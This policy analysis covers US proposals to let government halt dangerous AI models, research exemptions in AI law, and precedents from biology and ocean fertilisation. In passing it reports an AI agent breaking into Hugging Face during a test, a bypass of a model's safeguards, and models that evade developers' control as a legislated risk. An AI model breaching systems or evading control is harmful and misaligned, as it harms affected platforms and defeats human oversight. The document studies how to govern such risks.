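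The advisory did not define "under-tested", set a test that a model could pass, or give a deadline for a reply. Start-up founders protested at once. On 4 March the minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission and that the requirement would not apply to start-ups. The advisory itself contained no such exemption, so a start-up that relied on his post would have had little legal basis for its defence in court. He also called the process an insurance policy for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue, but the advisory did not promise the protection from lawsuits that a safe harbour would provide.

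On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable models instead. Lawyers had doubted from the start that an advisory could create a binding licence requirement. The episode was too short to show how such a requirement would affect releases, but it does show that an exemption gives little assurance when it exists only in a minister's post.

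### Who could halt a model under the US proposals

Most of the proposals before Congress would let a developer launch without permission, but let the government intervene if it can show a grave danger.

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also either give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commit a cyberattack or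 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, that would last at most 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to allow this. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis. It would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, so inaction would favour the developer.

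According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer may appeal the order by asking for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify it. The developer may then go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the D.C. Circuit.

Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic included no reasons, end date or conditions for lifting the restriction. The FRONTIER Act would require all three. It would also let the Secretary restrict particular users, uses or channels, or tie an order to a missing safeguard. Under the Act, Commerce could have ordered Fable 5 offline only until Anthropic blocked the reported bypass.

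It is doubtful that the bypass would have met the bill's standard, since officials published no estimate of the damage it could do. Anthropic's defence was that eight other models could produce the same exploit. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so pointing to competitors' models would not bring the exploit under that exclusion. Anthropic could still argue that help which any public chatbot gives is "publicly available" under the main definition.

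The bill makes this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to get around it by citing another ground, such as the risk from foreign military-intelligence users, which Commerce partly relied on in June.

Giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so an order that suspended only deployment would still allow outside testing. An order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of the model. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it may not bind a university group working alone with weights it has already downloaded.

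Anthropic's draft bill would move the decision to a federal judge in the District of Columbia, whom the Commerce Department would have to ask for a suspension, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites a Politico report of 16 October. The bill uses the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act but covers fewer sources of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls.

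The two bills differ in who bears the harm from a mistake. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales to a false alarm before the order lapsed. Under Anthropic's draft, the public would stay exposed to a dangerous model until the government had persuaded a judge, who would probably have no technical staff. Courts can act within a day or so in an emergency, so the delay could be short if Commerce has its evidence ready. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design after what happened to it in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

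On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a new outline that is closer to pre-clearance than the October draft. It includes independent safety testing, with government authority to block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei also floated a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

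The other proposals are less complete. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models judged unsafe and would allow challenges in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. In the House, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

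The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a covered incident. The bill exempts incidents that happen during red teaming or other structured testing, presumably so that companies don't have to report every successful attack in a test. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered this breach, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

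| Proposal | Who could halt a model | On what showing | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough for up to 45 days | Expedited hearing, then federal court |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm thresholds | The government must persuade the judge first |
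| Senate draft | The government; details under negotiation | Model judged unsafe | Federal court |
| SAFE AI Act outline | A federal emergency authority | Serious and immediate danger | Due process promised |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | Not described in press accounts |

A few proposals would require review before release. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would require federal approval for high-risk systems, after tests in isolated government facilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company".

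The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a milder design, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If the evaluators miss the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the agency's staffing limits how strong such a review can be, and that with about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

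### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by late November, according to *United States*, a survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

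After Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, Trahan began to rework the bill, possibly without Obernolte. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help to build new models. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the bill's text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. None of the reported changes concern the emergency orders.

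Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when any unpassed bill lapses and has to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for frontier AI safety rules, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain while the president belongs to the other party.

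## What do research exemptions in AI rules give academics?

A research exemption frees scientists from duties that a company would have if it did the same work for profit. The EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and the US export rules all contain one. These exemptions cover most work that stays inside a university, but they are less dependable once a group publishes a model, takes a company's money or tests a system on people. None of them requires a developer to let academics use its models.

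### Purpose, institution or release

Lawmakers can define exempt research by its purpose, by the institution that does it, or by the absence of any release.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exclusion depends on purpose, so companies can use it as well as universities.

New York bases its exemption on the type of institution. The RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), it does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models. A regulator can look up accreditation in minutes, but it has to infer purpose from documents and behaviour. The exemption does not cover independent scientists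 or non-profit laboratories, even if their work is academic.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a system until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion applies whatever the purpose of the work, so a company can rely on it while building a commercial product. China has a similar exclusion for AI that nobody offers to the public.

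US export law excludes research from its controls if the scientists intend to publish the results, which is nearly the opposite of the European approach. A group that posts its model online may therefore strengthen its case for exemption under US law but weaken it under European law.

### What the European exclusions leave out

Many academic models would fall outside the AI Act's main duties even without a research exclusion. Those duties apply to general-purpose models and to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, education and policing. The Act also prohibits a few practices, such as some kinds of emotion recognition. Most of these rules are irrelevant to a group that models ocean currents, but they matter to one that builds software to mark exams.

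The EU AI Act places a heavy burden on those it covers. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, document its design and data, and keep it accurate and secure. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for a prohibited practice (Wernick and Meding, 2025, *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*). The Act can also apply to researchers outside Europe if their system operates in the EU or targets the EU market.

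Article 2(6) applies only if a system is both developed and put into service for scientific purposes. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) applies this test to medical examples. A university that builds a system to analyse cancer images in the laboratory, and never uses it on patients, is exempt. A university that buys a company's lung cancer tool and uses it only for research is not exempt, because the company developed the tool for diagnosis. This may make little difference to the university, since most of the duties fall on the company that sold the tool. Meszaros and his co-authors consider it unclear whether the exemption covers a group that starts to build a melanoma detector for clinics, then changes its mind and finishes it purely for research.

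A more common difficulty is that academics now build on general-purpose models from companies. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, an analysis from the evaluator Apollo Research, notes that the exclusion's wording, "AI systems or AI models", leaves unclear how it applies when a purpose-built research system contains a model not built for science. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, would exempt people who merely use a general-purpose model for scientific research, but a recital cannot override an article.

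The Act does not define scientific research either, although it distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo borrows a definition from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. There, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. He reasons by analogy that scientific research would include deliberately training a model with a hidden flaw to study that flaw, but not patching weaknesses in a company's current systems.

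Pistillo admits that neither scale nor purpose always distinguishes research from product development. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but isn't product development, and a new training method that begins as pure science may be used in a commercial model a year later.

### Posting the weights

Major machine learning conferences encourage university groups that publish a paper to upload the model's weights to a site such as Hugging Face, so that others can check the result. Wernick and Meding argue that the upload could end both European exclusions. Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service but doesn't mention placing it on the market, and Article 2(8) applies only until the system is placed on the market or put into service, whichever comes first.

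Whether they are right depends largely on what "commercial activity" means. A free download can count as placing a model on the market, but only if the supplier acts in the course of a commercial activity. Under EU guidance on product law, that depends on how regularly someone supplies a product, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally don't count. A doctoral student who uploads one model with one paper looks much more like a hobbyist than a software company.

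Wernick and Meding reply that the Act also imposes duties on public authorities, so "commercial" must include professional work by non-profit bodies. This is not very convincing, because the Act can cover public authorities without reading "commercial" broadly. They can incur duties by putting a system into service for their own use, and the definition of putting into service has no commercial condition. On the narrower reading, a single academic upload is probably safe, but an institute that regularly releases models with company partners is at greater risk.

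The group can reduce its legal risk further by posting only the weights. The high-risk duties attach to AI systems, and a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. A web page where visitors can try the model is therefore more likely to trigger these duties than downloadable weights are. This is backwards for safety, since the group can take down a web page but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

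The Act's open-source exclusion does not cover high-risk systems, and it gives general-purpose models only partial relief. The group might choose a research-only licence to show its scientific purpose, but a general-purpose model under such a licence does not count as open source under the Act.

Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, also worry that fine-tuning a company's general-purpose model could turn a small research centre into a regulated provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative threshold of one third of the original model's training compute, although the paper describes the threshold as undefined. Very few academic fine-tuning projects come close to that figure.

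### Company money, spin-offs and real patients

Article 2(6) does not mention funding, so a company's money does not in itself end the exclusion. The exclusion depends on whether the company's involvement gives the system a second purpose. If the company pays for a study and lets the university publish the results, science can still be the only purpose. Science is probably not the only purpose if the company receives the system under the contract for use in its products. Researchers cannot always avoid working with companies. Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders require a company partner even for projects with no obvious application.

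A spin-off that sells the model must follow the ordinary rules from launch. Meszaros and his co-authors ask whether the earlier research then loses its exclusion retroactively. It probably does not, because the preamble describes research as excluded "without prejudice" to the duty to comply when a product results from it. In practice, though, the spin-off may have to document data and design choices that its founders never wrote down as students, so a group that might sell its work should keep those records from the start.

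Tests on real users are the clearest limit on the exemption in Article 2(8), which does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This term means a temporary trial of a system outside the laboratory for its intended purpose. For a high-risk system, the developer must either have a testing plan and meet rules on consent and oversight, or run the trial in a regulatory sandbox.

Even then, it can be hard to tell whether a test counts as a real-world test. Suppose a diagnostic system runs silently in a hospital, so that no doctor sees its predictions. Meszaros and colleagues think this may still count, because it tries the system out for diagnosis, whereas checking the hardware or the data link would not. The Act may therefore discourage silent running, which is a sensible precaution before letting a system influence treatment.

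### New York universities and US export rules

New York exempts academic research from everything in the relevant article of state law. The exemption does not depend on how the research is funded or whether the model is kept private. It also covers Empire AI, a consortium through which research institutions in the state share computing power. A university in Massachusetts gets no exemption, but the law would apply to it only if its frontier model had some connection with New York.

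California's frontier law, unlike New York's, has no university exemption, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The difference hardly matters at present, because both laws target the most advanced developers and no university is known to train models on that scale. New York's final text also does not cover distilled models, smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one, which a university could more easily afford to make. New York's exemption would mostly matter if legislators lowered the threshold or universities pooled enough computing power to cross it.

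The US export rules protect academics by excluding technology and software that result from "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A foreign doctoral student can receive such results in an American laboratory without a deemed export licence. A separate exclusion covers published information and software.

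The fundamental research exclusion covers what a project produces but not the controlled items it uses. If a company lends a laboratory unpublished, controlled software, the laboratory may need a licence before showing the source code to a foreign student. The university loses the exclusion if its contract lets the sponsor veto publication, but keeps it if the sponsor may only check a draft for patentable inventions or the sponsor's own confidential information.

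For now, these limits affect few AI projects. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Biden administration planned to put certain model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could still require a licence for a particular model, and the fundamental research exclusion would not help academics who only use that model.

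| Project | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act | US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university posts weights online | Disputed; probably safe for an occasional, non-commercial upload | Exempt if part of academic research | Normally excluded once public without restriction |
| A company funds the work | Excluded if science remains the sole purpose | Exempt if the university is doing academic research | Excluded unless the researchers accept limits on publication |
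| A spin-off sells the model | Ordinary duties from launch | Not exempt | Not excluded if the model stays private |
| The group tests on real users | Special rules if the system is high-risk | Exempt if part of academic research | Depends on publication, not on testing |

### Too vague to use, or wide enough to abuse?

Scholars agree that the European exclusions are vague but disagree about who will be harmed. Wernick and Meding expect researchers to hold back models that they could lawfully publish. Bizzaro and Napolitano say small research centres often have no compliance staff to work out what is excluded. They point to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, whose research provisions were meant to give flexibility but often produced paperwork instead. Others are less worried. Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar quoted by Wernick and Meding, considers the Act "largely not applicable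 to research activities".

Meszaros and colleagues also fear overcaution, but they describe ways to evade the rules too. In one invented example, a Belgian company trains a model at home and has an Indian contractor test it on patients in India. In another, a developer splits a diagnostic platform into three systems, submits one for approved testing in a hospital and secretly uses the trial to test the other two. The three authors think that such schemes would probably break the Act if they affected people in Europe.

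The two fears are compatible because they mostly concern different people. Academics are most exposed when they publish, since everyone can then see their work. A company has most to gain before release, when few outsiders can see its work and Article 2(8) does not require a scientific purpose. When the rules are unclear, a university's lawyers have little reason to risk a fine for one paper, while a large developer can afford to argue for the reading it prefers.

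The biggest question for frontier companies is whether using an unreleased model to help build the next one counts as research. Pistillo argues that it usually does not. On his reading, a company puts a system into service when its own staff begin to use it, which ends the exclusion in Article 2(8). Article 2(6) would not apply either, because improving the company's models is product-oriented. He acknowledges that the Act does not expressly mention such internal use and that the question remains open. His reading would close the most important loophole without removing any exemption from a university that studies models for their own sake.

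So far, this debate rests entirely on legal interpretation. Meszaros and colleagues say they analysed no empirical data. Wernick and Meding estimate a more than 50% chance that the Act will influence research, but they base this on experience with the GDPR, not on a count of unpublished models. They also think regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations, and expect the harm to come from cautious legal departments. There has been little opportunity to test these predictions because the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

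The Commission could settle much of the argument by explaining when academic publication counts as commercial. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on the research exemptions, alongside guidance on high-risk systems planned for 2026.

### Access that only the developer can give

All these exemptions remove legal duties, but a scientist who wants to study the most capable closed models also needs the developer's permission. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request certain data from very large platforms, including social media, but the research exclusions in its AI Act create no similar right to use a model.

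Anthropic and OpenAI instead offer vetted access, in which they decide whom to admit. Anthropic selects the organisations that join its Project Glasswing, and since June the government has had a say in the selection. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it also let individuals apply by verifying their identity. Applying individually is easier for an academic than persuading a developer to admit a whole university, but OpenAI kept its most permissive models for a smaller, invited group. Both companies said in 2025 that they would relax their biology filters for some vetted users.

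Such programmes suit a bank that wants to fix its own software better than they suit a scientist. The bank only needs the model to find the flaw, while the scientist has to publish the method, let other groups repeat the experiment and keep the same version available until they have done so. A developer can change or withdraw a model in the middle of a project, as Anthropic had to do overnight in June. The developer also has a conflict of interest when it selects participants, because it may be choosing the people who will criticise it. The same problem affects outside testers, who face further legal risks.

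Academics have complained about this since at least March 2024, when researchers argued in an open letter that company access programmes were underfunded, represented too few people and were not independent of the companies' interests. The researchers had direct experience, but their letter predates the current cyber and biology programmes and does not show how often these turn academics away. Measuring that would require the number of academic applications, the share refused, the waiting times and the projects applicants gave up, and neither company appears to have published those figures.

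## What did research exemptions do in earlier scientific pauses?

Research exemptions in AI law are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but other sciences have used them for decades. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974. In 2008 governments agreed to allow ocean fertilisation only for scientific research, and the US government stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014 and again in 2025. Two other US restrictions, on dangerous pathogens and on embryonic stem cells, left research legal but made it harder. Of these cases, researchers have tried to count the effects of only the last two.

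### Recombinant DNA: from a moratorium to broad exemptions

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another's, producing recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The committee asked only for caution with a third kind, which put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

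The moratorium needed no research exemption because it covered only a few named experiments. It had no legal force, but scientists are generally thought to have followed it.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

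The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, made these ideas a condition of its grants in June 1976. The NIH Guidelines sorted permitted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and banned six kinds, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. Companies that took no federal money did not have to comply, though many said they did.

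NIH then widened the exemptions in steps. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted five categories, including DNA that was not inside any organism or virus, and transfers between species that already exchange DNA in nature. By 1982 NIH had also exempted most experiments in baker's yeast and in K-12, the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, and had replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review.

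Some of the evidence for this came from experiments that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to postpone. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. The bacteria almost never infected the mice, whereas tiny doses of the virus itself did. NIH allowed the work only at the highest level of containment. If it had banned the experiment, regulators would have had much less reason to relax the rules for everyone else.

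Evidence was one of several causes. Scientists lobbied hard against a federal law on their research, and companies wanted to make drugs with the new methods. Critics complained that biologists were judging their own field, and the polyoma tests covered only one virus in one weakened host. Still, the exemptions for K-12 and yeast have lasted more than 40 years, and both organisms are now routine tools in laboratories and drug factories.

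While the Guidelines were strict, the limits of what they covered affected who could do which experiments. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which required the highest level of containment. The team went to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to do it, but failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Meanwhile, the start-up Genentech and its academic partners had built the gene from chemicals. The strict rules for genes taken from human cells did not apply to synthetic DNA, so they did not have to go abroad to do the work. Genentech announced success that September. It might have beaten the Harvard team anyway, because the synthetic method was scientifically promising.

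A year earlier, scientists at a leading laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the rat insulin gene using a new carrier molecule that they mistakenly thought they had permission to use. NIH's advisory committee had approved the carrier, but the director had not yet certified it. The scientists destroyed their clones and repeated the work with an older carrier.

### Gain-of-function research: exceptions one at a time

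Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new ability, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed between ferrets through the air. After an outcry, flu researchers voluntarily paused this work for about a year.

On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. A series of accidents at federal laboratories prompted the pause, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The government asked privately funded scientists to pause similar work, but could not require them to.

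NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists in charge, according to HHS, the US health department. A project could get an exception only if the head of the agency that funded it judged it urgently necessary for public health or national security. According to the *Meeting Minutes* (2014) of NSABB, a panel that advises the government on biosecurity, each case at NIH went from a programme officer to an internal committee, then to the leadership of NIH's infectious disease institute, and finally to the NIH director.

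The first exceptions went to work on animal models of MERS and SARS, which scientists need to test vaccines and drugs. MERS was causing serious outbreaks in the Middle East and had no good animal model. To make one, researchers may have to adapt the virus until it sickens mice, which is a gain of function. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then NIH director, said it had halted 21 projects and that exceptions had let ten of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS.

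Officials exempted nearly half of the projects they had stopped. This can be read as a success, since urgent work resumed and the rest waited. It also suggests that the definition was too broad, and an exemption written in advance for animal models would have spared several laboratories an interruption. Few projects were affected, but Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, told NSABB that the effect on each laboratory was significant.

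The pause was not meant to cover surveillance or the routine study of natural flu strains, but NIH had to send a clarification to every researcher it had first told was affected. Kawaoka told KCUR (2014) that his approved H5N1 studies would stop and that he needed guidance on whether the pause applied to some of his other projects. At least some work outside the intended scope was therefore in doubt for weeks. Neither source reports how many experiments scientists put off while they waited for an answer.

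Federal agencies that did their own research could decide for themselves whether the pause covered it, whereas university scientists had to ask a funder. An internal board at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decided that none of the agency's projects fell under the pause. The Department of Agriculture concluded the same about its bird flu research, because the work was done in poultry and rarely put natural bird viruses into mammals. Both judgements may have been correct, but the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch questioned the CDC's.

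Officials expected the review to take about a year. It took more than three, and NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 (NIH, 2017). HHS replaced the pause with P3CO, a process for reviewing proposals likely to create or use an enhanced version of a virus that could cause a pandemic. It exempted some categories of work, including surveillance and vaccine development. By early 2023 only three projects had gone through the departmental review, and the NSABB recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccines because such work can also produce a dangerous virus.

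The first two projects that HHS cleared under P3CO came from the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the public learned of this from the press months later. These approvals are weak evidence that individual exemptions go to well-connected scientists, because very few groups in the world were proposing such experiments and famous laboratories would have come first under almost any procedure. The ten earlier exceptions at least had a public health reason. Showing that connections mattered would require comparing successful applicants with similar unsuccessful ones, and there were too few of either for a fair test.

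### The second gain-of-function pause

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy. The order gave them 120 days, but they took more than 14 months.

Meanwhile, NIH leaders asked the infectious disease institute for a list of projects that might qualify. The staff drew one up, then removed the projects they judged harmless. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called this assessment inappropriate and said its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. According to press reports, there were dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis.

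Memoli had reason to distrust the shorter list, because the staff who made it worked for the institute that had chosen to fund those projects. But those staff also understood the experiments best. In 2014, NIH had used the same kind of sorting by experts to determine which projects the pause covered, and only about 20 were affected.

The new policy, released on 28 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that aims to produce certain dangerous outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences for society could be serious. These outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, more resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Work that might fall under the ban can get money only after it passes a risk-benefit analysis and a review by a new government-wide body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts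 Certain International Projects*.

The policy covers any biological agent that could produce such an outcome, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of named pathogens. A list is easy to apply but misses new or unlisted organisms. The broader test catches more, but it requires every federally funded life sciences laboratory to assess its own work. An institution that makes a false certification can lose its grant and up to five years of eligibility. University compliance offices are therefore likely to refer doubtful projects for review, even those that are probably safe.

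In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for a group that campaigns against such experiments, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy's broad wording because nobody can list every danger in advance. He notes that purely computational work is still allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. But the American Society for Microbiology says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the banned categories are so broad that the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but its effect will depend on how funders apply that exemption to basic research that might lead to a vaccine years later.

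Agencies had up to 120 days to write their guidance, which put implementation in mid-November 2026. It is too early to know how many projects the new board will clear or how long it will take to clear them.

### Ocean fertilisation: only science may proceed

Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or another nutrient to the sea so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. If the plankton sink when they die, some of the carbon stays in the deep ocean. In the 2000s several companies hoped to sell carbon credits for doing this, and oceanographers warned that nobody knew whether it worked or what it would do to marine life.

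In October 2008 the parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol, two treaties against dumping waste at sea, adopted a resolution on ocean fertilisation. Under the resolution, governments should allow ocean fertilisation only for "legitimate scientific research" and should assess each experiment individually.

The parties agreed on an assessment framework in 2010. A government first decides whether a proposal is really science. The proposal must address a question worth answering and go through peer review, and the scientists must commit to publishing the results. Nobody may make money directly from the experiment, and commercial interests may not influence its design. A proposal that passes then needs an environmental assessment covering the site, the likely effects and the monitoring. The government of the country concerned makes the final decision after consulting others that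 might be affected.

These conditions specify what separates research from a commercial trial, which the EU's AI Act leaves open. They are also demanding, because even the smallest experiment needs an assessment. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets laboratories make very small quantities of restricted chemicals with few formalities.

The first big test came in January 2009, before the framework existed. Environmental groups protested that an Indian-German experiment called LOHAFEX broke international rules while its German research ship was on its way to the Southern Ocean. Germany's research ministry halted the work, commissioned independent reviews and let it proceed about two weeks later. The scientists fertilised a patch of about 300 square kilometres. Plankton grew, but small animals ate much of the bloom and little carbon sank. As with the polyoma test, researchers could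 not have gathered this evidence about the restricted activity under a complete ban, though this time the evidence counted against the activity.

In 2012 a company owned by a Haida village in western Canada dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. It described the project as research but had no permit. The Canadian authorities investigated only after the iron was in the water. Requiring an assessment before granting a research exemption can only stop people who apply for the exemption or fear the penalty for not applying.

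The 2008 and 2010 resolutions are not binding. In 2013 the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the rules binding, but two-thirds of them must accept it before it takes effect, and only a handful had done so by 2025. Scientists ran about a dozen iron experiments in the open ocean between 1993 and 2009, and very few, if any, in the following decade. Some oceanographers blame the rules for the drop, but disappointing results and public hostility could also explain it, and the LOHAFEX experiment contributed to both.

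### What security rules cost pathogen researchers

Researchers have measured the effects of two other US restrictions. The first is the set of rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. After someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress made it a crime to possess a dangerous pathogen without a justification such as "bona fide research". Research on select agents stayed legal, but a second law, in 2002, required laboratories that hold them to register and their staff to pass a security check. By the end of 2012 there were over 400 registered facilities and about 13,000 approved people.

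In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) searched the scientific literature for signs that these laws had harmed research. They collected papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, and left out reviews and other papers that the rules could not have affected. They divided the number of papers by the US research money awarded. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent.

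| Organism | Select agent? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select-agent research. The effect seems smaller, because the cost per paper also rose by about half for the comparison organism. After adjusting for that, the rise is nearly fourfold for anthrax but only about one and a half times for Ebola.

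Even these figures probably overstate what the rules did. Federal money for biodefence surged after 2001, and papers often appear years after the grants that paid for them, so output per dollar would have dropped for a while even without new rules. Stephen Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, adds that the study did not account for a shift towards more expensive work, such as animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Morse works at the CDC, which helps to run the select-agent programme, so he has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. The study's researchers acknowledged that they could not match funding to particular papers (CIDRAP, 2010).

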